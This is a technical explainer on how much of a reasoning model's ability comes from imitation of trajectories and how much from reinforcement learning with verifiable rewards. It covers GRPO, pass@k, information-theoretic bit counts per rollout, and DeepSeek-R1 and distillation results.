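# How much of a reasoning model's ability comes from supervised training on trajectories, and how much from reinforcement learning

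## What are mid-training, fine-tuning on reasoning trajectories and reinforcement learning?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. OpenAI introduced the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, whose technical report made the training pipeline public. Developers first train a network to predict text, then continue with more selective text, then have it imitate worked solutions, and finally let it attempt problems by itself and reward successful attempts. Researchers disagree about which of these stages the ability to reason comes from, partly over the evidence and partly over what "comes from" means.

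### Three stages of next-token prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining it reads trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

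Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights, $T$ for the length of the text in tokens, $y_t$ for the $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ for all the tokens before it. $p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. This stage produces a base model.

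Mid-training usually uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. The term has no standard definition, and some papers call the same stage continued pretraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training (the later, narrower stages) whose dataset is more specialised than the pretraining data and intermediate in size. The term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024 (*OctoThinker*, 2025). Developers use mid-training to strengthen particular abilities; *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling long texts.

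Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Its data are pairs: a prompt $x$, such as a mathematics problem, and a response $y$ for the model to reproduce. For reasoning models the response is a reasoning trajectory, meaning the full written text of an attempt, with its intermediate steps and, for software agents, the actions taken and their results. The loss is almost the same as before:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

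In fine-tuning on reasoning trajectories, the model learns to produce the response, and the prompt serves only as context. Developers mostly generate the trajectories with an existing reasoning model, which is called distillation, rather than having people write them. The data can therefore include methods that the model being trained would never have come up with.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, provides the most complete public record of such a pipeline, including the data and intermediate models from every stage.

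| Stage | Data in Olmo 3 | What training optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text | probability of the next token |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code, question answering, instructions and reasoning traces | probability of the next token |
| SFT | about 2.3 million prompts with full responses | probability of each response token, given the prompt |
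| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | expected reward of the model's own responses |

The table leaves out two smaller steps. After mid-training, the model was extended to handle longer texts, and between SFT and reinforcement learning, it was trained on 200,000 pairs of better and worse responses.

Mid-training and SFT can overlap. Ettinger and colleagues put reasoning traces into Olmo 3's mid-training mix, some of them generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and formatted the instruction data there as ordinary text without the special markers that chat models use. Olmo 3 was therefore trained on a good deal of worked reasoning before SFT began. An experiment that skips SFT in a pipeline like this one still includes some imitation of trajectories.

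### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses only problems and an automatic check, called a verifier, without showing the model any solutions. For mathematics, the verifier compares the model's final answer with the known one; for code, it runs the program against tests. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, recalls that the team behind the name first considered "RL with Ground Truth rewards", but settled on "verifiable" because a test can confirm a program even when many different programs would be correct. Training repeatedly samples several attempts at each problem, scores them, and shifts the model towards the ones that scored well. Standard fine-tuning passes over its data once or twice, whereas RLVR may revisit the same problems hundreds of times.

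Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary. The model, seen as a probability distribution over outputs, is the policy $\pi_\theta$; this is the same object as $p_\theta$ above. One complete sampled attempt is a rollout. The model as it stands when this stage begins is the starting model. Training maximises the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x, y)\right]$$

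where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training problems, $R(x,y)$ is the verifier's score for response $y$ to problem $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over problems and over the responses that the model itself generates. When the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $J$ is simply the model's chance of solving a random training problem in one attempt. Learning from one's own current outputs in this way is on-policy learning. SFT on text from people or other models is off-policy.

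The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the de facto standard for RLVR and which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem the model produces a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each rollout then receives an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

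which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's spread (the standard deviation). A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. DeepSeek used groups of 16 for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

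Ettinger and colleagues omit GRPO's division by the spread because it inflates the weight of problems that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. DeepSeek-R1's developers added a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which Ettinger and colleagues also omit.

SFT and GRPO adjust the weights in much the same way. *DeepSeekMath* gives one formula for both. At each token, the update moves the weights in the direction that makes that token more probable, multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from a dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the text comes from the model and, leaving aside the limits just described, the coefficient is the rollout's advantage, which is the same for every token in it. A short trajectory, adapted from an example by Lambert in *The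 Rise of Reasoning Models*, shows the difference.

| Part of the text | Pretraining and mid-training | SFT | RLVR with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem: "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" | counts towards the loss | context only | context only |
| Working: "The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. 2 + 3 = 5, 5 + 5 = 10 … 58 + 19 = 77." | counts towards the loss | every token, coefficient 1 | every token, coefficient $A_i$ |
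| Answer: "77" | counts towards the loss | every token, coefficient 1 | every token, coefficient $A_i$; the verifier checks only this part |

Suppose that in another rollout the model lists the primes correctly but makes a mistake adding them. The verifier returns 0, and if some other rollout in the group succeeded, GRPO lowers the probability of the whole text, including the correct list. GRPO can also raise the probability of muddled working that reaches the right answer by luck. The method relies on many rollouts to average out such accidents. It also needs some rollouts to succeed, which may seldom happen on hard problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes rewards from verifiers as less noisy than human ratings but often rare.

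### Measuring ability with pass@k

A single attempt can understate what a model can do, so researchers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$.

In practice nobody knows $p$. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most later work uses. Draw $n$ attempts, with $n \geq k$, count the number $c$ that are correct, and compute

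$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The symbol $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ items from $n$, so the fraction is the share of all possible batches of $k$ attempts that contain only failures. Averaging the estimate over problems gives the benchmark score. With $n=10$, $c=1$ and $k=5$, the one correct attempt is in half of the possible batches, so the estimate is 0.5. Putting the observed success rate of 0.1 into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 0.41 instead. Chen and colleagues show that this simpler method is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average.

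Allowing more attempts can raise a model's score a great deal. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. A pass@k score also depends on how the attempts are sampled. For one Codex model, the best temperature, a setting that controls how varied the attempts are, was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. For example, on a hypothetical benchmark of two problems, a model might solve problem A with probability 0.3 and problem B with probability 0.01 before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it might solve A with probability 0.9 but never solve B.

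| Attempts ($k$) | Average pass@k before | Average pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

Training has nearly tripled average accuracy on a single attempt but cut the score at 256 attempts by almost half. The two models score the same at eight attempts. The trained model is better for anyone who needs one answer and can't check it. The untrained model is better for someone who has a reliable verifier and can run hundreds of attempts, since it solves problem B at least once in 256 tries about 92% of the time.

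### Sharpening, discovery and the word "source"

Problem A in this example shows sharpening, in which training makes a solution that the model could already sample more likely. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) introduced the formal definition of sharpening in a study of models that improve without outside feedback. It defines sharpening as tilting a base model towards the responses that the model already scores highly, for instance those to which it assigns the highest probability. In the debate about RLVR, the verifier's score replaces the model's own score. Discovery means that training enables the model to reach a solution that it would practically never have sampled before.

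The definition needs the word "practically" because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero, so a test of whether the base model *could* have produced a given solution would nearly always come out positive. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose asking instead about a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. A solution with probability 0.01 is unlikely to appear in one attempt but nearly certain to appear in five hundred, while one with probability $10^{-9}$ is out of reach on any ordinary budget. The line between sharpening and discovery therefore depends on the budget, and a claim about either is incomplete without a value for $k$.

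Li and Liu also write down what pure sharpening looks like. If training maximises reward with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the original distribution $p_0$, the ideal result is

$$q^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, this multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$, without changing the relative probabilities of the correct responses. At that value of $\beta$, a success rate of 0.01 would rise above 0.99, but a response with zero probability would stay at zero. Real training falls short of this ideal because it can reinforce only the solutions that appear in its rollouts.

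Neither concept is specific to one training method. SFT may bring in solutions that were out of the model's reach when the trajectories come from a stronger model, but may only sharpen what the model can already do when it trains on its own filtered outputs. Li and Liu argue that the distinction depends on where the candidate solutions come from.

The phrase "the source of a capability" is even less precise. People may use it to mean the stage whose removal would reduce accuracy the most, the stage that supplied the most information, or the stage that made the solution reachable at all. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on some problem from 0.01 to 0.9. In the first sense, reinforcement learning looks like the source, since single-attempt accuracy would be 0.89 lower without it. In the second sense, the supervised stages are the source, because a pass-or-fail reward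 carries at most one bit per rollout, however long the rollout is, while a demonstration supplies a target at every token. The supervised stages are also the source in the third sense, because the starting model would have found a solution within a hundred attempts with probability 0.63. If the success rate had started at $10^{-9}$ instead, the first two answers would be the same, but reinforcement learning would be the source in the third sense.

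How much performance drops when a stage is removed also depends on what the other stages contain. For example, SFT may look much less necessary if the mid-training data already include reasoning traces.

Some researchers hold that the supervised stages supply the ability and that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from post-training, states this most bluntly: "RL sharpens. It does not expand." *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had suggested the same after reinforcement learning improved its model's majority-vote accuracy but not its pass@k. Hu, Gu and colleagues summarize this line of work as "SFT explores, RL compresses" in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

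Others hold that reinforcement learning finds solutions the base model could not reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model trained on sub-tasks it can solve learns to combine them into lines of reasoning absent from the base model.

Another view is that the answer depends on the task and the starting model. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) argue that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only where pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are at the edge of what the model can already do.

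## Why would the starting model be expected to do most of the work?

A theoretical argument supports the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities the starting model already has. Supervised training supplies a target at every token, while a pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per rollout, so nearly all the information in a finished model must have entered it before reinforcement learning began. This doesn't settle whether nearly all the *ability* entered then too, and most of the disagreement is about that question.

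### How much information each stage delivers

In information theory, an observer who gave an event probability $p$ gains $-\log_2 p$ bits of information on learning that it happened. An event with even odds therefore gives 1 bit, and a one-in-a-thousand event gives about 10. The next-token loss is the same quantity with a different logarithm base, and it measures how much of a text the model failed to predict.

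Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates how much information a model can learn from each token in pretraining. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a token can provide at most that much to an untrained model. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the figure drops to about 11 bits. For most of pretraining, the next token is fairly predictable from context, so it provides about 3 bits. As a rough check, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about a trillion weights and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which also gives about 3 bits of storage per token.

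If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the verifier's verdict carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, the entropy of the reward. At $p = 0.5$ this is exactly 1 bit, the maximum. At $p = 0.001$ a success would be worth 10 bits but comes once in a thousand attempts, so it contributes 0.010. Failures are worth almost nothing each and contribute 0.0014. The total is about 0.011 bits per rollout.

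| Success rate $p$ | Bits from seeing an answer the model would give with probability $p$ | Bits from one graded attempt | Attempts per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.081 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.011 | 88 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 17 | 0.00018 | 5,500 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 30 | 0.00000003 | 32 million |

A demonstration gives at least as much information, on average, as a grade on a sampled attempt. If the table were extended to probabilities above 0.5, the graded attempt would appear to give more, but only because the second column leaves out the cases where some other answer is right. For example, if a model gives three candidate answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, seeing the right one provides 1.30 bits on average, while learning whether a sampled guess was right provides 0.89 bits.

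An update to billions of weights might seem able to carry more than the one bit that prompted it. *sft v rl* (2025) proves that it can't, at least in a simplified setting where each problem has one hidden answer $S$, the model writes a rollout $\tau$, and the verifier returns $r$. For any update $g$ that training computes from the rollout and the reward,

$$I(g;S)\;\le\; I\big((\tau,r);S\big)\;=\;I(S;r\mid\tau)\;\le\; H(r\mid\tau)\;\le\;1$$

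where $I(g;S)$ is the information that the update holds about the answer. The first step holds because processing data cannot add information to it. The second holds because the model wrote the rollout without seeing the answer, so only the reward depends on $S$. The rest follows because a yes-or-no variable has at most one bit of entropy. The rollout determines which weights move, and the reward supplies everything that the model did not already know. *STRIDE* (2026) derives the same ceiling and points out that rollouts with quite different mistakes all get the same zero, which gives no hint of where each went wrong.

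Sampling a group of rollouts on one problem raises the ceiling only to $\log_2(M+1)$ bits of information, where $M$ is the number of distinct final answers in the group. A group of 16, the size used to train DeepSeek-R1, can provide at most 4.1 bits, and only if all 16 answers differ.

The cost of each sample makes the comparison worse for reinforcement learning. A simple decomposition separates the two effects:

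$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}}=\frac{\text{samples}}{\text{FLOP}}\times\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}$$

A sample in pretraining is one token, while a sample in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a whole attempt at a problem, called a rollout. The model has to write each rollout token by token, which uses hardware less efficiently than reading existing text. Ord notes that DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and that its May 2025 version used about 23,000. At a round 10,000 tokens per rollout, reinforcement learning yields less than 1 bit of information, while the same amount of pretraining text yields roughly 30,000 bits. For agents on long software tasks, Ord guesses that each rollout takes a million output tokens, which would lower the yield to less than 1 bit per million tokens. A developer who split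 compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning with 10,000-token rollouts would get about 0.003% of the information from reinforcement learning.

The total information from RL is also small in absolute terms. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts 320,000 bits for a training run with 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 that skipped SFT, learned at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes, from 5.3 million rollouts. The ceiling for groups lowers that limit to 1.4 million bits. By comparison, pretraining on ten trillion tokens at 3 bits each provides 30 trillion bits.

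### Information content and contribution to ability

The strongest conclusion people draw from these figures is that language models still learn mostly by imitation, and that reinforcement learning adjusts them late in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies an older analogy to today's models, in which unsupervised learning is the bulk of a cake, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry.

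One way to compare the training stages is to count how many times each doubles the probability of a correct solution. Suppose a problem has a single correct answer, ten tokens long. A model that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 writes it with probability $10^{-50}$. If the supervised stages raise this to 0.001, they contribute about 156 doublings, or bits, since $\log_2(10^{47})\approx 156$. Reinforcement learning that raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.9 adds about 10 more.

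Defenders of the imitation thesis also cite two pieces of circumstantial evidence. The first is that reasoning models still write out their working in mostly readable language. Imitating human text keeps it readable, but a reward for correct answers alone does not, so a model that reinforcement learning had thoroughly remade should write something much stranger. The second is that AI companies still buy expert-written material to train on. Neither is decisive. A mathematician's judgement can change a great deal while their notes stay in plain English, and a model may likewise learn better when to backtrack or give up on an approach without its writing becoming strange.

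The calculations above support the claim that each hour of computing spent on reinforcement learning conveys far less information, but not the claim that each hour contributes far less to what the model can do. If a program crashes because of one wrong character, the correction contains a few bits and the rest of the program contains millions. Neither is useful without the other, so there is no good way to say what share of the usefulness came from the one character. Similarly, for the problem that went from 0.001 to 0.9, the last 10 of the 166 bits of selection are the difference between a model that nobody would use for the task and one that nearly always completes it.

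Bits also differ in what they affect. Pretraining text teaches details such as which bakery is known for which pastry and how a hurried commenter phrased a complaint. A habit such as checking an answer before submitting it takes very little information to specify but changes the outcome on thousands of problems. Ord concedes this and adds that the figures for both kinds of training are ceilings, and that a model may learn much less. The ceiling of one bit per rollout for reinforcement learning comes from rewarding only the final outcome. *sft v rl* shows that a separate pass-or-fail check at each of $T$ tokens would raise it to $T$ bits.

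Reinforcement learning can contribute a small part of a model's total ability and still justify the substantial share of computing that AI companies devote to it. After trillions of tokens, more pretraining improves a model only slightly, so the next dollar may be better spent on reinforcement learning. Pretraining also improves the model at everything people write about, including much that no customer wants, while developers aim reinforcement learning at chosen tasks. Imitating a stronger reasoning model would be cheaper where one exists, but a company at the frontier has none to imitate. The spending is therefore compatible with the bit counts, though it also implies that reinforcement learning produces something companies value and can't get more cheaply.

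Counting information leaves out the computation needed to use it. The rules of chess fit on a page and in principle determine the best move in every position, but working out that move takes an enormous amount of calculation. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar case in training on human preferences, where developers commonly fit a reward model to pairs of better and worse responses and then run reinforcement learning against it. The reward model can't contain more information than the pairs did, and sampling from the policy adds none. The paper proves that under idealised conditions this two-stage method produces the same model as fitting the policy to the pairs directly, though in practice the two-stage method often works better.

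Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations and found most support for a gap between generating and verifying. On many tasks, a rule for recognising good answers is simpler than a rule for producing them. A model can learn the simpler rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that do well by some simple rule. Their experiments used fairly small models writing summaries, so they do not show how large the effect is in mathematics. RLVR also has an advantage over their setting, because its verifier uses an answer key or a test, so each verdict adds new information. But even without new information, a training stage can add to a model's abilities through further computation on facts the model already had.

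### Why a few bits can go a long way

Reinforcement learning seems to improve language models more than the amount of information it provides would suggest. Practitioners report that models go from barely managing a task to doing it reliably within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and that ten updates sometimes produce a visible gain. No pretraining run achieves anything comparable in ten steps. These reports come from experience, not from a controlled comparison.

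A signal-to-noise account resolves the tension by separating the bits that bear on solving the problem from those that don't. Next-token prediction rewards the model for predicting every token, including the name of the child in a word problem, the choice between "so" and "therefore", and the layout of the answer. Only a few of these tokens bear on whether the solution is right. The rest are noise, and because the model adjusts to all of them at once, they can drown out the adjustments that matter. The reward in RLVR depends only on success. It supplies very few bits, but all of them concern the developers' objective, provided that the verifier measures it properly.

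Towards the end of pretraining, developers usually cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the loss then drops quickly even though the kind of data stays the same. Smaller updates average out more of the noise, so the model can learn finer regularities that it previously missed. On the signal-to-noise account, reinforcement learning has a similar effect on a single task by narrowing the objective. This would explain why the gains arrive so fast, and why they are large on the rewarded tasks and small elsewhere. The parallel with pretraining is suggestive, but nobody has shown that the same process is at work in both cases.

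*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version of the idea and tests it. With $k$ rollouts on a problem, the useful information is at most $k\cdot H(R)$ bits, where $H(R)$ is the entropy of the reward. Everything else in the rollouts is random variation. Features that help a rollout succeed correlate with the reward and the rest do not, so over repeated sampling the helpful features add up while the others cancel. A demonstration has no label to separate the steps that mattered from the incidental wording, so SFT has to store both. If this is right, reinforcement learning should still work when the update can store almost no information, and SFT should fail.

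To check this, the researchers froze the model's weights and let training change only a few numbers, which control fixed adjustments throughout the network. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model from Alibaba, on grade-school math word problems from the GSM8K dataset.

| Trainable numbers | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
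| 120 | 95% | 84% |

An update of thirteen numbers takes up 26 bytes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance. On harder mathematics, training 196 numbers gave 87% of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights, averaged over six benchmarks.

The experiment supports the claim that a few well-chosen bits can produce a large gain, but several details limit what it shows about reasoning. The same paper reports that the untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K under a different evaluation, so part of the rise from 76% may come from learning the expected answer format. The SFT runs also used solutions that the model had not written, so the comparison varies the source of the text as well as the objective. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change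 of style, such as writing longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Small updates helped only the larger models. These findings are consistent with the idea that a tiny change can produce a large gain because the starting model already has the ability.

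Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extend the finding beyond mathematics. They wanted a mathematical guarantee that a trained model would do well on new problems of the same kind, and such guarantees weaken as the description of the update gets longer. For rewards of 0 and 1, the largest part of the penalty to subtract from the measured accuracy is

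$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2}{2m}}$$

where $C$ is the size of the update in bits, $m$ the number of training problems and $n$ the number of sampled answers to each. With 500,000 problems and 64 answers, an update of 2 kilobytes costs about 12 percentage points. One 500 times larger would cost more than 100, and the guarantee would be empty. The update therefore has to fit into what Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes as a few kilobytes.

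The compressed updates kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary training in mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries, and the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the base model's by 9–51%. To produce them, Zhu and colleagues first ran reinforcement learning on a teacher with a looser limit on update size, then trained a small update to imitate the teacher token by token. Running reinforcement learning directly on the small update gave training rewards about 10% lower on mathematics. A small update can therefore hold most of what reinforcement learning finds, even though the search works better with a larger one.

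Thinking Machines compared SFT and reinforcement learning using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. With the smallest possible add-on, about 3 million weights for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, reinforcement learning performed as well as it did when training the full network. In SFT, small add-ons began to lag once the dataset exceeded what they could store. As the bit counts imply, SFT puts more information into the model, and reinforcement learning can work with less.

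Even if SFT on a model's own successful rollouts does worse than reinforcement learning, that is not evidence against bit counting. Proponents of the signal-to-noise account say it is, because SFT gets a target at every token. Their comparison is again a report from practice, and a later section covers the tests of it. *sft v rl* shows that a correct solution of any length carries $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ bits about the task, where $\alpha$ is the chance that the model would have produced such a solution by itself. A solution that the model finds once in a thousand attempts therefore carries about 10 bits. An expert can supply those bits without any sampling by the model. If the model has to find the solution itself, it needs a thousand rollouts on average, so it gets about 0.01 bits per rollout, almost exactly what reinforcement learning gets at that success rate. Training a model on its own correct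 outputs uses the same verifier judgments as reinforcement learning, so bit counting does not imply that it should do better.

The ratio of 30,000 to 1 compares all the information in a text with the information in a verdict. The formula counts only the information that bears on solving the problem, so a demonstration of something the model already manages half the time provides 1 bit, however long it is. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar overcount in distillation, where a teacher model grades each token that the student writes. The number of supervised tokens can greatly overstate what the student learns from them, because different positions in a text can push the weights in nearly the same direction.

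### Why reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds

When success is rare, demonstrations provide far more information than graded attempts. At a success rate of $10^{-9}$, a demonstration provides 30 bits and a graded attempt provides almost none. In GRPO, with a success rate of 0.001 and groups of 16, about 98% of groups contain no correct rollout, so the model learns nothing from them. The first success takes a thousand rollouts on average, or 10 million tokens at the length Ord assumes, and then produces one large, erratic update.

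*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes a small demonstration with models that solve puzzles by generating video. With a pass-or-fail reward, success on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle about connecting matching dots, it went from 2.4% to 2.5%. The researchers attribute the difference to how rarely the FlowFree model succeeded. But a 2.4% success rate still yields 0.16 bits per rollout, about a sixth of the rate on mazes, so entropy alone would predict slow progress rather than almost none. Progress evidently depends on how well training can use scarce information as well as on how much there is.

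Before reinforcement learning begins, mid-training and SFT must therefore raise the model's success rate enough for rollouts to carry information. They must also bring the model close to its intended final state, because a few million bits are enough to specify a small, precise change but not a language. Ordinary web text covers mathematics and general knowledge fairly well but contains few records of someone carrying out a long task with software tools, so developers add such records in mid-training. On the signal-to-noise account, mid-training is becoming more important because developers are using reinforcement learning on harder tasks.

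Earlier reinforcement learning usually started without a pretrained model. Programs that learned Atari video games from scratch had to learn everything from the score, including how to interpret the screen, and they needed vast amounts of play. They also had to explore, and an agent that settled into a bad strategy collected uninformative experience, so it struggled to improve. Larger networks helped little because the score provided too little information to train them. A pretrained language model has already learned a huge range of human behaviour before reinforcement learning begins, and so far reinforcement learning has mostly selected from that range without exploring far beyond it. When the range lacks a needed behaviour, developers tend to add it through better mid-training data.

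The same account offers a possible explanation for why reinforcement learning on language models is so delicate. Atari agents learned well from old recordings of their own play, but practitioners find that language models get worse when rollouts come from a slightly outdated copy of the model, or when the software that generates them rounds numbers differently from the software that trains on them. Morris and colleagues, for instance, had to correct for a mismatch of this kind. The proposed reason is that a model with little training can tolerate systematic error in exchange for steadier updates, whereas a heavily trained model is so finely tuned that most changes make it worse. This is the most speculative part of the account, because although practitioners know the sensitivity well, the explanation for it has not been directly tested.

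Ord draws a different conclusion from the shortage of bits. He expects reinforcement learning to produce depth without breadth. DeepMind's game-playing agents became superhuman at single games but transferred little from one to another, and Ord expects reasoning models to improve most on the subjects their developers train them on. This hypothesis is about where reinforcement learning contributes, and it allows for a very large contribution within those subjects.

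The information argument shows that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward cannot build an ability from nothing, so a useful starting model has to come from a source richer in information. But reinforcement learning can still add a lot, even on problems the starting model almost never solves. Suppose a problem needs fifteen similar steps, and the starting model gets each one right with probability 0.2. It solves the whole problem about three times in a hundred billion attempts, which is far too rare to learn from. It solves two-step problems of the same type 4% of the time, which is often enough to provide a usable signal. If practice on those raises the success rate per step to 0.95, and the skill carries over, the model will solve the fifteen-step problem 46% of the time. Reinforcement learning has then contributed a little over 2 bits of selection per step, or nearly 34 bits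 over the whole problem, and the model can find a solution that no feasible amount of sampling would have produced before.

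## How far does imitating reasoning trajectories get without reinforcement learning?

Imitation alone takes a model a long way, as expected, since a demonstration carries more information than a graded attempt. At small and medium sizes, it has often beaten reinforcement learning. But nearly all the good demonstrations come from models that had already been through reinforcement learning, which complicates the result.

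### DeepSeek tried both routes

DeepSeek started both of its reasoning models from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights. For R1-Zero, it skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and directly applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, as *DeepSeek-R1* describes. It gave equal weight to rewards for correct answers and for putting the working and the answer between the right tags. It prompted the model to reason before answering, without any hint about how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternative approaches.

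R1-Zero's working was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek alternated the two kinds of training.

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of general answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1-Dev1 | SFT on a few thousand readable trajectories | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1-Dev2 | RL on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1-Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
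| R1 | RL on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

On competition mathematics, the model produced by the full training sequence scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero. The main benefit of the sequence was that people could read the model's output and use it.

The 800,000 examples matter most for the question of imitation. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each problem from the checkpoint produced by the first round of RL, and kept the correct ones that didn't mix languages or ramble. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, translation and other general tasks. The examples average 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion tokens.

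DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on this data, without reinforcement learning. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. The 7-billion-weight model scored 55.5%, and the 32-billion-weight model scored 72.6%.

To test whether Qwen2.5-32B could reach the same performance without distillation, DeepSeek also trained it with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on problems in mathematics, code and science.

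| Benchmark | RL on the 32B model | SFT on DeepSeek's trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

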